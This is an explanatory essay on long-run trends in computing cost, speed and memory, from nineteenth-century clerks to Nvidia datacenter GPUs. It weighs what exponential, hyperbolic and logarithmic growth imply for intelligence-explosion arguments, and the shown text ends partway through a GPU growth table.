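# The growth of computing speed and memory, and what it implies for how fast software can outpace people

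## What is being measured, and how exponential and logarithmic curves differ

Computing has become faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential pace for more than a century, first with mechanical calculators and then with electronic machines. A calculation now costs trillions of times less than it did when clerks worked it out by hand. Memory, which holds a machine's data, has improved in a similar way but more slowly. The best-known part of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

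In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Twenty years later the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued that once machines design processors, each faster processor speeds up the design of the next, so the design cycle keeps shortening. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that either explosion could happen without the other.

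The argument from cheap computing to runaway machines has four steps:

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper.
2. At some point a machine has as much computing power as a human brain.
3. More computing power yields better thinking, or the same thinking done faster.
4. Faster thinkers speed up the research that improves computers and programs, so the whole process accelerates.

Each step needs its own evidence. A long record of falling prices supports the claim about cost, but it doesn't help compare machines with brains. That comparison requires an estimate of what the brain does in the machine's units. Even a machine with enough computing power still needs a program to use it. Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion seriously, but in 2010 he thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to timing.

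The claim about research is the easiest to assume without noticing. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, asked how Moore's law, which he took as a doubling every 18 months, would change if engineers at the chip maker Intel had computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that the doubling time would become 19 months or 17, respectively, because as far as he knew, computing power was not what limited the engineers. His guess applies to computers as tools for human engineers. Machines that did the engineering themselves would be a different case, though they too might have to wait for experiments and factories.

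### What "computing speed" can mean

The usual unit today is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine does each second. Forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction can be an addition, a comparison, or the fetching of a number from memory, so no exact rate converts MIPS into FLOP/s. FLOP counts also need care, since many chips do more operations per second when the numbers have fewer digits.

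"Computing speed" can mean the speed of one processor that executes instructions in sequence. This determines how fast a task runs when every step needs the result of the step before, since extra processors can't speed up such a task. Engineers measure it by clock frequency (cycles per second) or with tests such as SPECint, which times a single processor core on a single stream of instructions. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) says that clock frequency rose extremely slowly over the preceding 15 years.

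Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, after inflation. It can rise while no single processor gets faster, because a chip can hold more processors that work side by side. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, measured it in instructions per second per $1,000. For AI chips, it has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research institute's running statistics. A chip can cost more than an older one and still have better price-performance. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the company's P100 from 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

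A training run, the long computation in which an AI system learns from data, is measured by its total number of operations, in FLOP, rather than by its speed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years for that, and 100,000 such chips running without a pause would need 58 days. According to Epoch AI, the total for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is much faster than price-performance has grown, because developers also use more chips and train for longer.

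Another measure is the total computation installed worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity sold each quarter is a separate series, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports has doubled every nine months since 2024. A single developer's supply can grow faster than the world's for a while, as Epoch AI reports Anthropic's and OpenAI's have. It expects this gap to matter less once the top companies hold a much larger share of the total.

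A quoted doubling time of five months probably refers to the computation used in training runs, while one near two years probably refers to the amount of computation a dollar buys. Neither figure measures how fast a single chain of reasoning can run.

Memory is measured by capacity, the amount of data a machine can hold, and bandwidth, the amount it can move between memory and processor each second. A processor that has to read 100 gigabytes at one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) per second needs a tenth of a second to do so, however fast its arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year. It tracks this total because bandwidth can limit AI systems in use more often than arithmetic does.

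### The shapes of the curves

An exponentially growing quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If x₀ is its starting value, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time, then

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every log 2 / log g years. At 49% growth a year, it doubles every 1.7 years, and at fivefold growth a year, every 5.2 months.

On an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, an exponential curve lies almost flat and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios (1, 10, 100), the same curve is a straight line. The apparent take-off comes from the ordinary scale, on which the last few doublings always far exceed everything before them. Kurzweil retells the story of the inventor who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the next, and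 so on. The first half of the board holds about 4 billion grains and the whole board about 18 million trillion, although the rate of doubling never changes. Kurzweil warns that a short stretch of an exponential looks straight, so people who extend their recent experience expect too little. The arithmetic is right, provided the exponential continues.

Hyperbolic growth is a stronger claim. Its simplest formula is

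x(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T a fixed date. The time to the next doubling is always half the time left before T. Eight years before T the quantity needs four years to double, then two years, then one, and at T the formula gives infinity. On a logarithmic scale the curve still bends upward. An exponential has a constant percentage growth rate, while here the percentage rate rises with the quantity itself.

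Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, relies on this difference. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and it can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth. As a caution, Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 population model that fitted the rapid growth of the time and predicted an infinite world population by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A formula that gives an infinite value at some date must stop being accurate before then, but how large the quantity gets first remains an open question.

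Power laws and logarithmic returns relate an output to an input and do not include time. In the table, x is the input, such as computing power, y is the output, such as skill at some task, and a, b and k are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Rule | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | x = x₀ · 2^(t/d) | Equal periods multiply x by the same factor | Nearly flat, then steep | Straight line |
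| Hyperbolic growth | x = C / (T − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | Vertical at T | Bends upward, vertical at T |
| Power law | y = a · x^b | Each tenfold of x multiplies y by 10^b | Flattens if b is between 0 and 1 | Straight line if both axes are logarithmic |
| Logarithmic returns | y = a + k · log₁₀ x | Each tenfold of x adds k to y | Flattens strongly | Straight line if only the input axis is logarithmic |

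What matters for the argument is what happens when the input itself grows exponentially. Under a power law the output grows exponentially too, with a doubling time of d/b. If computing power doubles every two years and b is 0.5, the output doubles every four. Under logarithmic returns the result is different in kind. Putting the exponential formula into the logarithmic one gives

y(t) = a + k · log₁₀ x₀ + 0.301 · k · t/d

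where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. Everything in that expression is constant except t, so the output rises along a straight line in time. The logarithm cancels the exponential.

Power-law and logarithmic returns can be hard to tell apart in data. With b = 0.05, a millionfold increase in input only doubles the output, and the power-law curve is close to a logarithm over that range. Noisy records can therefore fit either formula, even though the two diverge at larger inputs. Economists usually assume a power law, but Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, concluded from five case studies that linear gains required exponentially more computing.

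### A million times the computing, sixty points of ability

Suppose computing power doubles every two years for 40 years, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points to the score on some test of ability. Twenty doublings multiply computing power by about a million, which is six tenfold increases. The score therefore rises by 60 points over the 40 years, at a steady 1.5 points a year.

Gaining the next 60 points takes another millionfold increase in computing power, and going from there to 240 points takes a further trillionfold increase. Thorstad (2022) concludes in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if ability grows this slowly with computing power, computing power would need to grow faster than exponentially for ability to grow exponentially.

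Real indicators sometimes have this shape. Since September 2024, the frontier score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while the computation used in leading training runs has kept multiplying. But more computation is not the only cause. The line became steeper when models that reason at length before answering arrived, and models without that ability gained only 6 points a year.

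The same logarithmic relationship could weaken the feedback from better machines to better research. In a January 2018 post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) notes that computer chess ratings rose almost linearly for over 30 years while the underlying computing grew exponentially. If designing machines works the same way, intelligence would improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. CITP considers this plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

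Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agrees that the relation is logarithmic but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, he writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that social and economic value grows super-exponentially as intelligence increases linearly. If that were true, the flattening in intelligence would not carry over to value, because an exponential function of a logarithm is a power law, and a super-exponential function of a logarithm eventually outgrows any power law. But the essay contains no measurement of how value grows with intelligence. The feedback argument also depends on how much intelligence speeds up research, not on its social and economic value.

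### From a hundredth of the human level to a hundred times it

A quantity that grows from one hundredth of the human level to a hundred times that level increases by a factor of 10,000. This takes about 13.3 doublings, since 2^13.3 is about 10,000. If each doubling takes two years, the growth takes about 27 years. If each takes four months, slightly less than the doubling time of training computation, it takes about 4.4 years.

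Half of that time passes before the machine reaches the human level. Going from half the human level to twice it takes only two doublings, or four years at the slow pace and eight months at the fast one. This arithmetic is behind the worry that machines will pass people and then pull away quickly, and it requires only ordinary exponential growth.

"A hundred times the human level" has a clear meaning for speed but no agreed meaning for intelligence. A machine that needs one hour for a job that takes a person a hundred hours is a hundred times faster, whatever units are used. Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and also work a million times faster, and says that an hour would then bring a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the whole century, and the calculation leaves out the extra intelligence.

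Chalmers says his argument assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and he does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. Thorstad questions the same assumption. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, and Thorstad asks anyone who claims this to explain what the number refers to.

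Thorstad's challenge is fair, but the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as chess ratings show. Only the difference between two players' Elo ratings matters for predicting results. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, and adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so a player with twice the rating is not twice as good. Elo differences can also be converted into odds of winning, which double with every 120 points. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent double every three years, which is exponential growth.

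## The cost and speed of computation from 1850 to about 2005

The economist William Nordhaus (2007) compiled the longest careful record of computing costs in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. It covers the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from pencil and paper through mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes to the personal computers of 2006. The devices are hard to compare because they did such different work. People using a 1905 adding machine multiplied by adding repeatedly, while SPEC2000, a set of programs for testing PCs a century later, includes chess, face recognition and a crash simulation.

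### Putting clerks and computers on one scale

Nordhaus sets the computing power of a person with pencil and paper at one. That person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Part of the evidence is a 1909 booklet from the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk takes nine minutes to add by hand and a minute and a half to do the same adding with a Burroughs machine. Nordhaus also ran his own tests.

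Until the Second World War nearly all commercial machines only added, so addition time is enough to rank them. To connect addition with later measures, Nordhaus uses a formula by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University:

power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator approximates the information in one operation, in bits. The denominator is the average time an operation takes, in seconds, assuming seven additions to every multiplication. For the clerk, a five-digit number is 16.6 bits long and the memory holds a single digit, or 3.3 bits. The numerator is 16.0 and the denominator is 16.1, so the clerk's power is about one, as intended.

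For computers built between World War II and about 1975, Nordhaus relies on an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts the time a machine spends moving data in and out. Knight's two datasets cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 from 1963 to 1967, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). They list how many seconds of computing time a dollar would rent on each machine, since most users rented computers then. Knight based his mix of operations on real work, using 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. For later machines, Nordhaus uses benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of programs.

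Errors could accumulate in an index chained from so many links. As a check, the economist Ray Fair had a 1.7 GHz Dell PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Based on the timings, Moravec's formula makes the PC 470 billion times as powerful as the clerk, while the chained index makes it 410 billion times as powerful, so the index has not drifted far, at least for plain arithmetic.

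The price of computing is then the hourly cost of a machine divided by its power. Nordhaus charges 10% of the purchase price a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and spreads the total over 2,000 hours of use, so a $10,000 machine costs a dollar an hour. He adds running costs, which for an adding machine were mostly the clerk's wage.

Official statistics instead estimate what buyers pay for a faster clock, more memory or a larger disk, and adjust the price of computers for changes in those components. Nordhaus objects that this measures what goes into a computer rather than what comes out. An earlier working paper, Nordhaus (2001), *The Progress of Computing*, compares this to judging the price of a Mozart recording by the price of musicians and string instruments. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by roughly 20% a year after inflation, while Nordhaus's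 price of computing power fell by about 51% a year over nearly the same period. Part of the gap arises because people buy more than computation. In late 2005, for example, the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218. But in Nordhaus's own example, leaving out the other parts changes the yearly decline only from 45% to 48%, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in method.

### Trillions, nearly all of them since the 1940s

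By 2006 computers were about 2 trillion times as powerful as the clerk. A dollar, after inflation, bought about 7 trillion times as much computation as in 1850. An hour's wages bought 73 trillion times as much, because real wages had risen too. Nordhaus's abstract gives the range as 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, slightly wider than the range in his table of results.

Very little of this gain came before the Second World War. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. A statistical test for a change in the trend gives 1944 as the most likely year, though it can't reliably distinguish 1944 from the years around it. The table shows his estimates for each period. The rates are logarithmic (continuously compounded), so a decline of 69.3% a year is a halving every year.

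| Period | Yearly fall in the price of computing power | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century (statistically no trend) |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

Since 1945 the average improvement has been 45% a year on this logarithmic scale, which is 57% a year in ordinary terms, or a doubling every year and a half. The 2001 working paper gives 55% a year for 1940 to 2001, or a doubling every 1.6 years. Nordhaus's 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing* lowers this to close to 50%, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Over 61 years this small difference matters, because growth of 55% a year multiplies computing power about 400 billion times and growth of 50% only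 about 55 billion times.

Other data support the post-war rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long series, including one by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's data. Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, a doubling time of 1.7 years. FLOP/s per dollar grew more slowly, tenfold every 7.7 years, so the measured rate depends somewhat on the unit even when the machines are similar.

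### Why Moravec and Nordhaus disagree about the years before the war

*Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plots how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. It reports a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. These gains are about ten and twenty doublings, so the doubling time was about four years in the first period and two in the second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) adds that the doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s.

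Nordhaus and Moravec roughly agree on 1945 to 1980, for which Nordhaus estimates a doubling every 1.9 years. They differ widely on the pre-war years. Nordhaus's tenfold gain in a century is a doubling every 30 years, while Moravec estimates one every four years.

One reason is the quality of the early data. Nordhaus started from figures published by Moravec and Kurzweil. He asked both how they had derived the performance of the earliest machines but got no useful answer. With the help of Eric Weese at Yale, he found at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. In the 2002 version, he wrote that Moravec's data had little documentation and that some of it was inaccurate, so he set out to check everything against original sources.

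The two series also measure cost differently. Moravec uses the price of the machine, while Nordhaus also includes the operator's wage. A Victor adding machine of 1919 cost about $100, and in Nordhaus's 2002 appendix the purchase makes up only 2% of the cost of a calculation. The clerk's wage was nearly all of the cost, so a cheaper machine could hardly lower the total.

The choice of machines at either end matters even more. After an Adding Tabulator of 1907, no machine in the appendix computes more cheaply until the Atanasoff–Berry Computer, an early electronic machine, in 1942. Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943, cut the cost per computation by almost another factor of three, making it about 80 times cheaper than a Marchant calculator of 1935. Yet the Harvard Mark I, a relay machine of 1944, computed at almost the same cost as a clerk with a pencil. Adding one or two of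 the first electronic machines to a series that ends with calculators therefore turns apparent stagnation into a sharp fall in cost.

Even the estimate of a human clerk's computing speed is uncertain. Nordhaus's 2001 working paper equates a 1 MIPS machine with about 12 million clerks, while the published article equates it with 150 million. This twelvefold revision is larger than the whole gain he reports for the century before the war. He warns that his figures for the period before 1945 are subject to large errors, and AI Impacts calls the growth before the 1940s "ambiguous and small", which seems the fairest reading. Moravec's thousandfold gain could be right for some measure of machine price, but forecasts shouldn't rely on it much.

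A forecaster in 1940 who extended either series would have badly underestimated later growth. Nordhaus's pre-war trend implied another tenfold gain by about 2040, and Moravec's four-year doubling implied a 33,000-fold gain by 2000. Nordhaus's post-war rate of 55% a year implies a gain by 2000 several million times larger than Moravec's trend did. The post-war trend then continued through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors to microprocessors. So a long trend can break within a few years when the underlying technology changes, or continue through several such changes, and forecasters couldn't have told which would happen from the curve alone. The break in the 1940s was upward, but a break could also be downward.

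### What Moore claimed, and how transistors became speed

In a 1965 article, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Both forecasts were about the number of components on a chip, not directly about its speed.

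The popular version, that speed doubles every 18 months, goes back to David House, another Intel executive, who reasoned that chips would gain from faster transistors as well as from more of them. Nordhaus makes the common mistake of giving 18 months as Moore's own revised forecast. People also often extend Moore's law from transistor counts to speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom uses it to extrapolate processor speed and estimate when machines will have enough raw power to match a human intellect. Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Over 30 years, speed grows a billionfold if it doubles every 12 months, a millionfold if every 18 months, and about 33,000-fold if every 24 months.

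Still, in this period more transistors did bring more speed. The definition of MIPS shows how:

MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)

Smaller transistors switch faster, which raises the clock rate. Until about 2005, they could switch faster without using more power per unit of chip area, a rule called Dennard scaling. Fitting more transistors on a chip also let designers reduce the cycles needed per instruction, for instance by adding circuits that execute two instructions at once or by keeping frequently used data on the chip.

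Figures in the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *A Brief History of Computing, starting in 150 BC* show both effects. A 100 MHz Pentium of 1994 had 3 million transistors and ran at 120 MIPS, slightly more than one instruction per clock cycle. A 1 GHz Pentium III of 2000 had 10 million transistors and ran at more than 1,000 MIPS. The number of transistors roughly tripled while speed rose more than eightfold, mostly because of the faster clock. Over a longer period, faster clocks account for less of the gain. Between the 1980s and 2000–2006, the median clock rate in Nordhaus's sample rose about 220-fold and median computing power about 5,600-fold. The remaining factor of 25 comes from more work per cycle, and perhaps partly from changing benchmarks.

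This is why Nordhaus finds that performance from 1982 to 2001 grew 18% a year faster than even the 18-month version of Moore's law would indicate. Moore's law also can't explain the whole trend, because computing had been getting cheaper rapidly since the 1940s, well before integrated circuits came into wide use.

Shrinking the parts also saved electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, close to Nordhaus's rate for computations per dollar. Without these savings, faster computers would have needed too much power to be practical. ENIAC, the electronic computer completed around 1946, drew about 150 kilowatts. In Nordhaus's 2002 tables, a typical PC of 2000 has about a million times ENIAC's computing power. At ENIAC's efficiency, that PC would have needed about 150 gigawatts, the output of some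 150 large power stations.

### Was the growth faster than exponential?

On a logarithmic scale, Moravec's curve bends upward, which he read as an accelerating rate of innovation. If he is right, a forecaster who extends a straight line will underestimate future growth.

Moravec's figures need not imply hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time falls to zero along a straight line. His doubling time falls from four years around 1920 to two around 1960, and at that rate it would reach zero at about 2000. But it then falls only to one year by 1997, and at that slower rate it would reach zero in the 2030s. A doubling time that halves about every 40 years fits his figures better, and growth of that kind accelerates forever without becoming infinite.

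Nordhaus's table shows even less regularity. From 1945 the doubling time lengthens for three decades, then drops sharply, then lengthens a little. A series that starts in 1900 bends upward because it includes the break of the 1940s. One that starts in 1945 is roughly straight with a sag in the middle, one that starts in 1975 accelerates dramatically, and one that starts in 1985 slows slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Nordhaus could not explain the slow years of the 1960s and 1970s.

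In Nordhaus's data, whether growth was still speeding up at the turn of the century also depends on where the series is divided into periods. The 2002 version starts a new period at the beginning of each decade, and growth is fastest in the last one, at 80% a year for 1990–2001 compared with 70% for the 1980s. The published article divides the series in the middle of each decade and includes a few more years of data, and its fastest growth is in 1985–1995.

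Changes in the mix of machines can also bend the curve. Moravec noticed that his data points lie closer together in the 1990s and attributed this to competition driving out underperforming machines. If so, part of the upward bend comes from their disappearance, which would raise the average even if the best machines were improving no faster than before. Adding small machines to the sample has the opposite effect on speed. In Nordhaus's data, median computing power only doubled between the 1970s and the 1980s, as cheap PCs joined the mainframes, and then rose almost 270-fold by the 1990s. Including supercomputers would also shift the price series, since IBM's Blue Horizon, at its 2002 list price, cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell PC.

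Benchmarks add further noise. Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 PCs over 11 months and found that performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. He asked the publishers about the gap and learned of no reason for it. An error that large would match many of the differences in growth between decades that might be read as acceleration.

There is also a purely mathematical reason to expect a chart that joins different technologies to bend upward. Suppose each technology improves exponentially at its own constant rate, so that each is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If users always switch to the cheapest technology, the combined record follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upward, even if no single technology accelerates. The curve will bend again only if another technology with a steeper line appears, and past bends can't show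 that one will.

The many charts with the same upward bend are weaker evidence for it than their number suggests, because some of them share data. Kurzweil, whose theory of accelerating returns treats the trend as one continuous process, lists Moravec's data among the sources of his chart *Exponential Growth of Computing*. Two of the four long-run efforts that AI Impacts examined build on Moravec's data, so they can't independently confirm his pre-war figures, which account for much of the bend.

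There is good evidence that progress accelerated with the change to electronic machines in the 1940s and fair evidence that it did so again around 1985, but poor evidence that the doubling time shortened steadily. Moravec saw hints in his graph that the doubling time would shorten further, which later data can test. AI Impacts found that between about 2011 and 2017 the cheapest hardware was on course to improve tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of three to five years.

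## Computing since 2005: slower clocks, parallel chips and physical limits

The slow price declines that AI Impacts measured after 2011 followed a change in how chips improve. Until about 2005, each new generation of processors had more transistors and a faster clock. Since then, transistor counts have kept growing while clock rates have hardly moved, and most of the gain has come from putting more processing units on a chip.

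### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. Each time it switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, so its power consumption is roughly proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to these quantities when a transistor shrinks. Suppose that a new generation of chips makes every dimension 1.4 times smaller:

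1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. The capacitance of each transistor falls by a factor of 1.4.
3. Engineers lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same. V² therefore halves.
4. The smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast.

Each transistor uses (1/1.4) × (1/2) × 1.4 = 1/2 as much power, so twice as many transistors produce the same heat in the same area. This is Dennard scaling, and it gave chip designers a faster clock and twice the transistors for no extra power.

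The additional transistors also made each processor faster, though less than proportionally. Under a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a single processor's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count, so doubling the count adds 41%. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* combines this with the 40% gain in clock rate to get a doubling of performance per generation. Over the 20 years before 2005, processors became about 1,000 times faster, a doubling every two years.

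Lowering the voltage was the step that failed, because a transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. To work at a lower supply voltage, a transistor must also turn on at a lower voltage, and each tenth of a volt taken off the turn-on voltage raises the leakage roughly tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with features one micrometre wide to about 10% in chips with features a tenth as wide.

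In the early 2000s the industry's forecasters expected leakage to overtake switching power by the end of the decade, but it didn't. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement in which leakage was below 2% of a processor's energy use. Engineers had redesigned the transistor and stopped cutting the voltage at the old pace. But if the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up by 40% each generation, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the one it replaces. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per unit of area doubles. Holding the clock rate steady as well limits the increase to 40%. Chips were already nearly as hot as their cooling could handle, so designers stopped raising clock speeds.

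### From one fast processor to many

According to Pollack's rule, doubling the number of transistors in a processor makes it 1.4 times as fast. Designers could instead use the added transistors to build a second processor, and the two together could do up to twice as much work as one, provided the work can be divided.

Tests of ordinary processors show the effect. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) uses results from SPEC, an industry consortium that times computers on real programs. SPEC publishes one score for how quickly a computer finishes a single task and another for how many tasks it completes in a given time. The table converts the paper's estimates for programs that work with whole numbers into yearly growth rates.

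| Period | Speed on a single task | Tasks completed per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2005 | 33% a year (doubling in 2.4 years) | 32% a year (doubling in 2.5 years) |
| 2005–2015 | 17% a year (4.3 years) | 42% a year (2.0 years) |
| After 2015 | 9% a year (7.9 years) | 20% a year (3.9 years) |

Before 2005, single-task speed and throughput rose together. Growth in single-task speed then slowed immediately, while throughput grew even faster for another decade. At the rate since 2015, a tenfold gain in single-task speed takes 26 years, compared with eight years at the rate before 2005.

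Graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images and now do most AI computation, do far more work in parallel. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a clock rate of 1.83 GHz, less than twice that of the Pentium III of 2000. But it contains nearly 17,000 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and special circuits for matrices. At its peak it completes about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, while the Pentium III completed slightly more than one instruction per cycle.

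These units help only if there is enough independent work for them. In a long chain of additions where each needs the previous result, all but one of the H100's units would sit idle, and a desktop processor with a faster clock would probably finish first. Many tasks can be only partly divided. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* gives the example of running totals, for which the best possible speed-up on a list of n numbers is about n / log n. A standard parallel sorting method reaches only n / log² n. For a million numbers, the speed-up is about 50,000 for the totals and 2,500 for the sorting, even with unlimited processors and ignoring constant factors. Multiplying large matrices, which makes up most of the work in today's AI systems, divides much better because a computer can calculate each entry of the result separately.

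This weakens one link in the argument from cheap computing to runaway machines. Solomonoff's speed explosion requires each generation of machines to think faster than the last. Since 2005, however, cheaper computing has mostly let people run more work in parallel, and has no longer made a single sequence of steps much faster. If the price of computing falls a hundredfold, the same budget can run a hundred times as many machine researchers at the old pace. Running one researcher a hundred times faster is harder, because designers must split each of its steps among more units, and whatever they can't split limits the gain (Amdahl's law). Neural networks leave some room for such splitting, because each step contains a very large number of independent multiplications.

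### When computing stopped getting cheaper so fast

Coyle and Hampton also matched the test results to processor prices, using Nordhaus's formula for the cost of capital, and estimated a separate trend for each of three periods. For GPUs they used prices and peak speeds that Epoch AI had compiled. Their results table labels the rates as percentages, but they are base-ten logarithms, so a printed fall of 9.0 means the cost fell by about 19% a year. The results below are in terms of computing per dollar.

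| Period | Ordinary processors, average of four tests | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% a year (doubling in 1.5 years) | No data |
| 2005–2015 | 23% a year (3.4 years) | 39% a year from 2006 (2.1 years) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% a year (21 years) | 21% a year (3.7 years) |

The growth rate for 2000–2005 happens to equal Nordhaus's average since 1945. After 2005, estimated prices fell much more slowly, and the change is statistically significant in three of the four tests. The paper's abstract says the fall in cost did not slow until the mid-2010s, but that timing is correct only for throughput.

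The near-standstill after 2015 is less certain. It depends partly on one of the four tests, the speed of a single task with fractional numbers, where the cost of computing rose by 15% a year. Without that test, the average improvement is about 9% a year. The result also depends on the choice of periods. When Coyle and Hampton moved the breaks to 2006, 2013 and 2017, computing per dollar got slightly worse between 2013 and 2017 and then improved by 16% a year, which looks more like a pause than a lasting slowdown.

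Buyers were also switching to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much of the world's computing ran on them, so they tried three assumptions. If GPUs still had a share of only 5% by 2022, computing per dollar improved by 4% a year after 2015. If they had reached 50%, it improved by 21% a year, almost as fast as in the decade before. The slowdown was therefore severe for people running ordinary programs on ordinary processors, but mild for those who could move their work to GPUs.

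The transistors themselves also improved more slowly. According to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, transistor density now takes more than three years to double, compared with the two years Moore forecast in 1975. Density measures this progress better than transistor count, which also rises when manufacturers make larger chips or package several together, even if the transistors are no smaller.

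The paper argues that density never followed a true exponential. It proposes that the logarithm of density grows in proportion to t / ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. On a logarithmic chart, this curve keeps rising but gradually becomes less steep. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula implies a doubling time of only about 2.3 years in 2022, so it doesn't fully account for the slowdown the paper reports. The paper compares the curves on charts but doesn't test its formula against an exponential whose rate dropped after 2005, so the evidence for this particular curve is weak, though there is good evidence that density growth has slowed.

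### Nvidia's datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025

Most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia. The most detailed study of its products is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026). They collected specifications for 102 GPUs, every datacenter model they could identify from the first generation in 2006 to the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each quantity.

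Different kinds of arithmetic are treated separately because a number with more bits is more precise but takes more circuitry to process. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Weather models and other scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while neural networks work well with 16 or fewer.

| Quantity, all datacenter GPUs | Growth per year | Doubling time |
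|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| Peak speed, 32-bit | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Peak speed, 64-bit, chips with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 years |
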